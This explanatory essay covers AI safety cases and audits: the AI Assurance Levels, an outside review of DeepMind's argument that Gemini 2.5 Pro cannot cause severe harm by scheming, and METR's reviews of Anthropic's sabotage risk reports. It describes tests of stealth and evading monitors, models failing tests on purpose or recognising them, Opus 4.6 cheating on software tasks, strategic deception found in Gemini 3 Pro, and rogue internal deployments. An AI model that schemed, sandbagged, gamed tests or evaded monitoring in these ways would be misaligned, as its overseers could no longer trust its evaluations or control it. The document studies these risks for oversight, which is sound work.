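Sometimes a client wants facts without a verdict. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, the practitioner carries them out and reports the results, and readers draw their own conclusions. The IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), which governs this work, states that such an engagement is not an audit or any other form of assurance. The results must be objectively verifiable facts. The client must acknowledge that the checks suit the engagement's purpose, and the practitioner must refuse the job if they know the checks are unsuitable.

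Suppose the retailer and a practitioner agree on a check of 300 random refunds, and the practitioner reports that two were wrong. At 95% confidence, this result supports only the claim that the error rate is at most about 2.1%. At that rate the worst month would cost £10,500, which is over the limit. The report is accurate, but a reader might see that 0.7% of the sample was wrong and mistakenly conclude that the retailer's claim of at most 1% is true.

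In some outside testing of AI models, a laboratory similarly runs an agreed set of tests and publishes the scores. Those scores can be useful evidence in a safety case, but the laboratory has not judged whether the tests were enough to support the developer's safety claim. An auditor giving assurance would have to make that judgment. The auditor also chooses the checks and adds more when something looks wrong.

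### The "non-negative" response

Safety engineers also need a way to comment on an unfinished safety case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a British defence standard that calls for three versions: a preliminary case once the team has settled the requirements, an interim case after the initial design, and an operational case just before the system enters service.

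Leaving the safety case until the end of design can be expensive. At Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, designers of a new plant completed a firm proposal before anyone considered its safety case. Its hazards made a convincing case impossible. The designers produced a second proposal, again without considering the safety case, and more serious problems emerged. They reached an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when they made the safety case part of the requirements.

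An early reviewer cannot approve the system because much of the evidence does not exist yet. SCSC therefore advises teams to seek a "non-negative" response from the people who will eventually have to accept the system. This response means that the case so far has no serious flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence.

In a non-negative response, as in limited assurance, reviewers report that they found nothing wrong. Limited assurance covers a finished claim and requires a meaningful amount of work, whereas reviewers who give a non-negative response can still reject the final version. The retailer could seek a non-negative response before its agent had issued any refunds. A favourable answer would mean that if the retailer's three claims were true, losses would stay under £10,000. It could not cover the error rate, because there would be no refunds to check. The retailer would be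 misusing the response if it later told its board that the reviewers had approved the agent.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Protection against deception by the company | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
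|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Can query several versions of the model and turn safety filters on or off; sees limited internal information | Almost none: the auditor largely takes the company's word | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also sees some model internals, samples of test logs, safety cases and incident records; interviews staff | Catches carelessness and cherry-picked results, but assumes no active deception | Early to mid-2026 |
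| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; may examine any system or decision | Catches most concealment, but not the most sophisticated | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also has tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Designed to catch determined deception, including small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

The sample conclusion for AAL-1 uses accountants' negative wording. After three weeks of testing, the auditors report "no evidence" that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

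At the higher levels, auditors also assess the whole company, not only individual models. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can protect its public product well but guard the model itself poorly, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the company's safeguards. An AAL-1 verdict on one product would not cover this risk.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. That group could be defined as companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best at the time. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their estimated dates for reaching these two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. They suggest that AAL-4 might eventually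 be necessary to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

They also estimate costs, though they call the figures very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

### Objections to the scale

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 review would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards, but they include it because it provides more evidence than a company's assessment of itself. The label could confuse accountants, whose "limited assurance" extends to just below reasonable assurance and so might also cover an AAL-2 audit. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

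The level measures confidence in the auditor's finding, though a reader could also mistake it for a safety grade. According to the paper, an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, but most published findings will probably be positive because companies can fix problems before publication. A reader who sees "AAL-3" still has to read the finding, and should ask what the company changed during the audit.

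Auditors with more access still lack criteria for "safe enough." IAASB notes that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and the same holds for the AALs. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and by letting auditors set their own criteria. But best practice for the most capable models is still new.

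The scale also deals mainly with deception by companies, although a model may conceal things too. The paper does have AAL-2 auditors look for sandbagging and AAL-3 auditors study the models' internal workings in depth. But it lists unknown weaknesses in alignment methods among the doubts that remain at AAL-3, and in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could read the models' internal activity still misclassified most of them. An AAL-3 auditor could therefore be confident that the company had been honest and still not know whether the model had hidden an ability from everyone.

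## The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In April 2026, six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett published an audit of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. They describe both their methods and their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, so readers can assess the review as well as the safety case.

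### DeepMind's argument

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) made the safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the skill to do severe harm even if its aims were bad, which would be easier to show than that its aims are good.

The argument combines two claims. The necessity claim is that a scheming model can cause severe harm only if it has both basic situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get past oversight) at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The inability claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the argument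 and applies it to three dangers: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

DeepMind supported the inability claim with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent that can close more tickets by breaking the company's rules, but loses points if a check catches it. The model attempted each test 50 times. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model, counts two of the stealth tests and two of the awareness tests as solved. The model failed every attempt at eight of the awareness tests. On two of the stealth tests it did about as well as people, with success rates of roughly 44% and 35%.

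DeepMind released the tests for others to use, drew the argument as a diagram, and listed reasons why it might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues call the case unusually explicit for the industry, and they could not have done their review without that explicitness.

### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which came to roughly four person-months across the team. Together they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents, and they did not test the model. They therefore had less access than auditors would have at AAL-1, the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels.

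The reviewers first studied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, the method they used. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it, so that nobody's first impression would steer the others. For the same reason, they recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm before reading the developer's account.

During the solo reading, the reviewers between them noticed many of the problems they later worked out in detail, and those with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. When they returned to their notes from this reading at the end, they found points that nobody had followed up. One was that DeepMind treats scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, but a model could have it in part. Barrett and colleagues do not report how many problems they found at each stage, so readers cannot tell how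 much the remaining weeks added.

The reviewers spent some of those weeks reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the system. They write that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material.

### Purpose, scope and setting

The reviewers could not tell which decision the safety case was meant to support. They listed 14 possible purposes, from justifying the model's release to heading off regulation. Google's documents gave mixed evidence. The model card, a short public summary of the model, cites the safety case. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as exploratory and "intended for illustration only".

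The top-level claim was also broader than the argument. DeepMind's diagram states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only harm through scheming. A misaligned model could also do harm openly or by mistake. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

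Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm" either. In another paper, DeepMind described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the threshold. The reviewers needed a threshold, so they drew on a New York AI law and a British government risk scale and settled on a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

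DeepMind applied its argument to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. To decide how rigorous the case should be, the reviewers used three factors from the car industry: how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, and whether anyone could control it. They concluded from all three that the case needed the rigour expected for a highly critical system.

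The reviewers also had to work out what the "system" was. They divided it into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its actions, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. This is slightly unfair, because Google reports that it gave the model extra software during the tests to help it plan. The reviewers' point about memory is stronger, because most of the tests lasted a single session.

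DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but set no measurable conditions under which the conclusion would lapse sooner. Developers are working to improve models' planning and their ability to understand what people are thinking because customers want these abilities, but they would also help a model scheme.

### Whether severe harm requires stealth

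To test the necessity claim, the reviewers looked for counterexamples to one of its premises, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and found two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a change to a powerful system got past the usual controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

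The CrowdStrike outage is the better example. It cost more than the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it disproves the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount, so its loss would not count as severe.

DeepMind could reply that an accident is not scheming, and that a company which misses an occasional mistake might still catch someone who sets out to do damage. But that would defend a narrower claim about scheming, and DeepMind chose the broad one. The reviewers mention in passing the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid huge unauthorised bets. His conduct was much closer to scheming, and shows that an employee can cause enormous losses on purpose. The case also gives DeepMind some support, because the trader had to hide what he was doing.

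DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the premise about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning in the text. DeepMind cites two sources as expert consensus that scheming requires situational awareness. One of them also describes ways a model can go wrong without it, such as exploiting flaws in its training rewards.

The reviewers then worked out their own scenarios for severe harm. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, a colleague approves its faulty change, and a cloud outage hits hospitals, airlines and payment firms. Stealth and situational awareness might make this more likely, but they aren't required. Scenarios like this count against DeepMind's broad claim but have little bearing on the narrower one, because the model need not be scheming.

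### How far the tests support the inability claim

Barrett and colleagues graded the test results as "moderate confirmation" that the model did poorly at the specific tasks DeepMind set. They found only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the stealth or situational awareness that would matter in deployment. The awareness tests provided weak evidence largely because most of them repeated one task.

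Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind meaningful support. In one, the model had to cover up what it had done, and in the other it had to get past a monitor. It did badly at both. The customer support test contributed less, because a model could fail it through poor planning. The model matched people on the other two tests, and the reviewers counted these results as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. One of these two tests, in which the model tries to sway a person's decision, measures persuasion more than stealth.

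The scoring rule also affects how many tests count as solved. In its cybersecurity tests, Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once on three awareness tests, but Google counts only two as solved, so it must have applied a stricter rule there. According to the reviewers, DeepMind called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". A single success in 50 attempts could matter, because a deployed model may get thousands of chances. By the discovery sampling formula, even 50 failures in a row support only the claim that the model succeeds less than about 6% of the time on that one test.

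The inability claim requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, which makes it easier to support. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the reader can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one, but only 64% sure that it lacks both. The reviewers want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both, because one ability may be enough if, for example, the model's instructions happen to contain the information it would otherwise have to work out.

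The judgements are not independent either, because both sets of results would be misleading if the model failed the tests on purpose. The 96% also depends on the necessity claim. A reader who thinks that claim has a 70% chance of being true would have about 67% confidence in the whole argument (0.7 × 0.96).

### The three counter-cases

The reviewers also built three counter-cases, in which they argue only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

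The counter-case about evaluations contains six arguments, and the reviewers hold that any one of them, if strong enough, would undermine DeepMind's conclusion. Most concern weaknesses in the tests and the limits of testing a model only from the outside. The most interesting is a charge of circularity. DeepMind admitted that the model might have failed on purpose, but did nothing to rule this out. A model would need some situational awareness to see a reason to fail, so DeepMind was assuming what it was trying to show, that the model lacked this ability. The charge is fair, but its importance depends on how likely deliberate failure was, and the reviewers have no evidence that it happened. Google reports that the model often failed to reason through its situation, which suggests a real lack of ability but does not prove it.

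In their counter-case about human oversight, the reviewers question DeepMind's assumption that staff would oversee an AI model at least as well as they oversee each other. DeepMind did not specify who would check the model's work, how quickly they could step in, or who could shut it down. Models work faster than people and can produce more than people have time to check, and every copy of a model has the same flaws. Human checkers also get tired and may come to trust a model that is usually right. If AI models write the software that monitors AI models, oversight may weaken further. DeepMind had raised several of these worries itself.

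In the last counter-case, the reviewers object that DeepMind relied entirely on tests of the finished model. They also wanted evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls changes, who can stop a release, and whether its safety staff are competent. Change control matters here because Google's own report applies its conclusion to versions up to June 2025, although Google ran the stealth and awareness tests on a preview version from March. The later versions may have been no more capable, but the safety case needed an argument for that.

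Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general. They also found a published sketch of a safety case about cyberattacks that attached evidence directly to a claim, with no argument connecting them. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in DeepMind's diagram and describe the shortcomings they found as typical of the field.

### How well the review holds up

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards they would use for a decision to deploy a model. If Phuong and colleagues meant only to explore a method, it would be unreasonable to fault them for leaving out numerical risk targets or a hazard log.

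The best justification for the stricter standard is in a Google report that the reviewers do not discuss. In November 2025, Google reused the argument and most of the tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Google again called the approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. But outside testers had found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. The stricter standard was fair because Google was no longer only exploring when it used the argument to discount a warning about a model it was releasing.

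The reviewers had a stake in Assurance 2.0, the method they used, because one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped devise it. The paper credits the method with bringing the important concerns to light, but nobody reviewed the same safety case with another method for comparison, and many of the problems were apparent on the first reading. Some findings are only breaches of the method's conventions. For example, DeepMind argues that either of two claims is enough, which the method's guidance discourages. The reviewers got little direct use out of its formal weighing of evidence. Their most important findings do not depend on the method, since anyone can check that DeepMind left severe harm undefined and that most of the awareness tests repeat one task.

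The review's appendix lists 20 defeaters, but the reviewers acknowledge that DeepMind had already noted ten of them. For those ten, they mainly criticize DeepMind for expecting the safety case to hold for the near future without estimating the risk each defeater posed or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

### What remained undecided

Barrett and colleagues' findings resemble two of an accountant's standard verdicts, though they did not use those terms. They reached something like an adverse conclusion on whether the published safety case supports its top-level claim, since they found faults in its definitions, its necessity claim and its tests. Their position on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could in fact cause severe harm by scheming is closer to a disclaimer, because they ran no tests of their own and a badly supported claim can still be true.

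The question about that model had also become much less urgent by the time the review appeared, almost a year after the safety case and well after DeepMind's four-month window. It is harder to show that Google's newer models are safe. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, could not rule out that the model had reached various risk thresholds. The model was also much better than earlier ones at recognising tests.

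DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Google revised its policy ten days before the date on the review, and the revised *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with some of the same problems. It defines internal deployment as release to Google employees only, and singles out high-risk uses such as building security systems or automating AI research. It also replaces the exploratory approach to misalignment with a formal threshold for stealth and situational awareness, and Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from any model that reaches it. The glossary still has no entry for severe harm.

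Google's revised policy requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of its "critical" thresholds. The threshold for stealth and situational awareness is in a lower tier, which requires only a risk assessment. Google treats the risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable. Whether Google must write a safety case therefore depends partly on a judgement about whether the model has a dangerous ability, but the policy does not require a safety case for that judgement.

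## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Barrett and colleagues worked mostly from what DeepMind had published, but the evaluator METR has had much more help from Anthropic. METR released five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and Anthropic showed it non-public material for each one. METR agreed every time that the risk was low, but it was often less satisfied with Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

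### The rating scale

In its first three reviews, METR split each report into its main claims and graded every claim on three criteria. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is realistic about the strength of its evidence. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic has explained the evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily fill. Agreement is whether METR believes the claim, because of either the report or other things it knows.

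METR gives each of the first two points one of three grades. "Sufficient" means that METR found at most minor issues. "Significant issues" (called "non-critical" in the first review) means that at least one problem leaves meaningful uncertainty about the claim but does not affect the report's key conclusion. "Critical issues" means that a problem makes METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. METR did not give the worst grade in any of the three reviews.

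A reviewer can grade a claim well on one point and badly on another. Suppose the retailer rechecks only refunds under £20, describes the sample openly, and claims that its agent errs at most 1% of the time. A reviewer using METR's scale could grade the information as sufficient but find significant issues with the rigour. The reviewer could still agree with the claim after checking a sample of 299 refunds of all sizes and finding no errors.

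### October 2025: the pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as practice for reports that Anthropic's safety policy might later require. It considered nine ways in which a model could sabotage the people using it, such as poisoning the training data of future models or skewing decisions inside governments. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

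METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes two months of work. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from its tests for signs of misalignment. They could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

The reviewers also listed ten assumptions that their verdict would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Two of these were that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic had never seen the model underperform on purpose. Anthropic answered, though METR may not publish the answers. Such a checklist takes an auditor little effort, and a company that has left out a fact must then either disclose it or give a false answer.

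METR then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, because if one employee in five knew something that contradicted an answer, interviewing one employee at random would miss it 80% of the time.

The checklist did expose one error. Before it answers, Opus 4 writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, which monitors can read for signs of bad intent. If a developer penalises a model for suspicious remarks there, the model may learn to omit them without changing its behaviour. Anthropic first indicated that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

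METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4 was over the claim that a deceptive model would almost certainly give itself away somewhere in its reasoning. METR found this plausible for complicated plans, but thought a model could learn simple habits, such as concealing a goal or recognising a test, without ever putting them into words. It called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and warned that Anthropic's tests might not reveal it. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and experience with earlier models suggested the problem was unlikely.

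An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Much of the drop came from Anthropic revising its report in response, so the published verdict applies to a better argument than the one METR first read. METR could not directly verify some of what it learned, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It acknowledged that it had taken many answers on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

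### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic sent METR a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and answered more than two dozen questions about it. After seeing METR's draft review, Anthropic revised the report and sent a new version on 3 March. METR published a review of each version, so readers can see that the revision fixed two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had looked for the origin of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, when they could also arise in other stages of training.

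In the second document, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible". METR graded the information behind this conclusion as sufficient but found significant issues with its rigour. Anthropic supported the conclusion with four general claims, which METR graded as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
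|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model trained under current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| 2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
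| 4. Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The second claim is easy to accept because it is only that Anthropic looked and found nothing. It is reassuring only if the third claim is also true, and METR was uncertain about the third. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including some designed to tempt a misaligned model into misbehaving. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not investigated in depth how often it did so or how this changed its behaviour.

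METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a software task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it tested the two models with different equipment and checks. None of this behaviour amounted to a coherent dangerous goal, but an assessment that misses minor misbehaviour may also miss something more serious.

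The doubt about the third claim also affected other parts of the report. Anthropic's case depended on the alignment assessment for three of the eight pathways to sabotage it considered this time: subtly poor work on safety research, poisoned training data and sabotaged decisions in governments. METR found significant issues with the rigour of all three arguments and only "mostly" agreed with them.

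The other major objection was that Anthropic had offered little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence on this point was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. When it measured how well the model could conceal its reasoning, it did not use strong methods, such as further training, to bring out the model's full ability.

METR still accepted the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. METR wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. The strength of this evidence depends on the danger. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has hidden dangerous goals, and that such a model would have a 20% chance of causing a visible incident in those weeks, the absence of one should lower the 5% only to about 4%.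 The reduction would be even smaller for several of the eight pathways, because harms such as poisoning a future model's training data are unlikely to be noticed within weeks.

### Redactions and private answers

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR read them all. It judged the redactions on four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed;
- whether its stated reasons were right;
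- whether it had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency;
- whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and the fifth to public safety. METR found these reasons broadly accurate, although one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. For the fifth, METR would have added operational security as a reason. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. The redacted passages did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

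Anthropic disclosed some information only in messages to METR's reviewers, and some of those messages changed the review. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published this information. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had, and METR originally complained that Anthropic had not analysed why. METR withdrew the complaint after Anthropic explained the cause privately. METR also wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning reveals its decisions to cheat, and dropped the issue when Anthropic replied that it generally does on the test in question.

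Another exchange only reduced an issue from significant to minor. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded the pursuit of power. Anthropic told METR more about the results, including that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which removed much of METR's concern.

METR marked each issue it had settled in this way, so readers know where they are relying on its judgement. This is weaker than a corrected report, because neither readers nor the next outside reviewer can check the explanation.

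Anthropic's private answers also revealed errors in its published evidence. Anthropic had published results on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. Because the mistake exaggerated the danger, correcting it made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. SCSC's rule about mistakes in the evidence applies even when a mistake overstates the danger.

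### May 2026: a sound conclusion on inadequate evidence

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's broader risk report, dated February 2026. The concern is that a model able to do research on its own could advance dangerous technology, or AI itself, faster than people could respond. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low.

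Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability no longer helped, because its models already scored near the top. It therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR had criticised in March. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey much more closely. Anthropic's argument had four steps:

- None of the 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given better software around it.
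- Opus 4.6 is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
- AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
- The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

METR found problems at every step. The lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all thought it was zero. Supporting a claim of very low risk requires distinguishing these two cases, and METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%.

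Five of the 16 had first given higher answers. Three had said that a replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have found out if some of the other 11 had also misread the question, in the opposite direction.

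METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR's March review had repeated the mistake, stating that all five had changed their answers. METR found the error only when it asked about the survey in more detail. This supports the nuclear inspectors' practice of following a few strands down to the data.

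The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Its opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use the survey in deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading described abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people judge these things well, because its randomised trial of how AI affects programmers' productivity had given it reason to distrust programmers' impressions of their own work.

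Even a perfect survey would have left the last two steps of the argument weak. Anthropic had given no argument that AI research would be automated before, say, biological research. A model could also be dangerous without fully replacing researchers. If it wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI could advance much faster.

These objections are undercutting defeaters, not evidence that Opus 4.6 can automate research. METR had other reasons to believe that it cannot. It had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low, but stated that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show it. In a summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably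 have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone.

The lack of public reports over those months is much better evidence against this ability than it was against hidden goals. A model that could do a researcher's job would be very useful, and many users would try to use it that way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has this ability, and a 90% chance that a model with it would have shown it publicly in that time. With no such reports, the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to about 2.4%.

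In its table of ratings, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but was "uncertain" whether the inability to fully automate research was enough to show this. METR's finding on whether the section properly supports that conclusion is close to what an accountant would call an adverse opinion.

METR's scale does not fully separate the quality of an argument from confidence in its conclusion, because a flaw counts as critical only if it changes the reviewer's mind about the conclusion. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and graded some of the same issues as critical if the answers were not good enough. A grade of "significant issues" therefore reflects how worried METR was in the end, and only indirectly how bad the argument was.

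A safety case needs a good argument even when its conclusion is right, because it has to support a decision at the time someone makes it. Months of public use could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release Opus 4.6, and they provide little evidence about the next model. The section did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. If the retailer bases its claim about refund errors on a poll of its staff, and the bank's records later happen to confirm the claim, the retailer has been lucky with this agent and still has no way to judge the agent that replaces it.

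### Anthropic's response

Anthropic mostly responded to the reviews by correcting its reports. In the section on automated research, METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee had not answered the survey, and to add that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, a word the report had left out. METR wrote one review of the section as it stood and another that assumed these corrections. It recommends the original review, and promised a further one if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinions.

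Those corrections fix only the description of the survey. The updated review still lists four significant issues and three minor ones. Most concern the design of the evidence, which Anthropic could improve only by collecting new evidence for a later report.

### A report on four companies

METR has also made assessments that do not start from a company's own argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents working inside a company operate without its permission or control. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust. The report does not cover less direct ways in which agents might undermine human control.

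This is consistent with METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, where it agreed that persistent rogue deployments inside Anthropic contributed little to the risk of catastrophe. But a reviewer of a company's report mostly judges the dangers the company chose to write about, in the company's terms. In the four-company pilot, METR chose the question and could apply it to all four companies. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

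A METR researcher spent several weeks that year inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reported weaknesses in this monitoring but judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers newer models, including Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It now lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, one of METR's main concerns in March. When the report came out, nobody outside the company had publicly reviewed it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, now had the power to demand an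 outside audit of the reports but had not used it.

METR reviewed two sections of the report that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR staff received the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October. Their verdict therefore deserves about as much weight as limited assurance. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after showing Anthropic their draft. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says the reviewers questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

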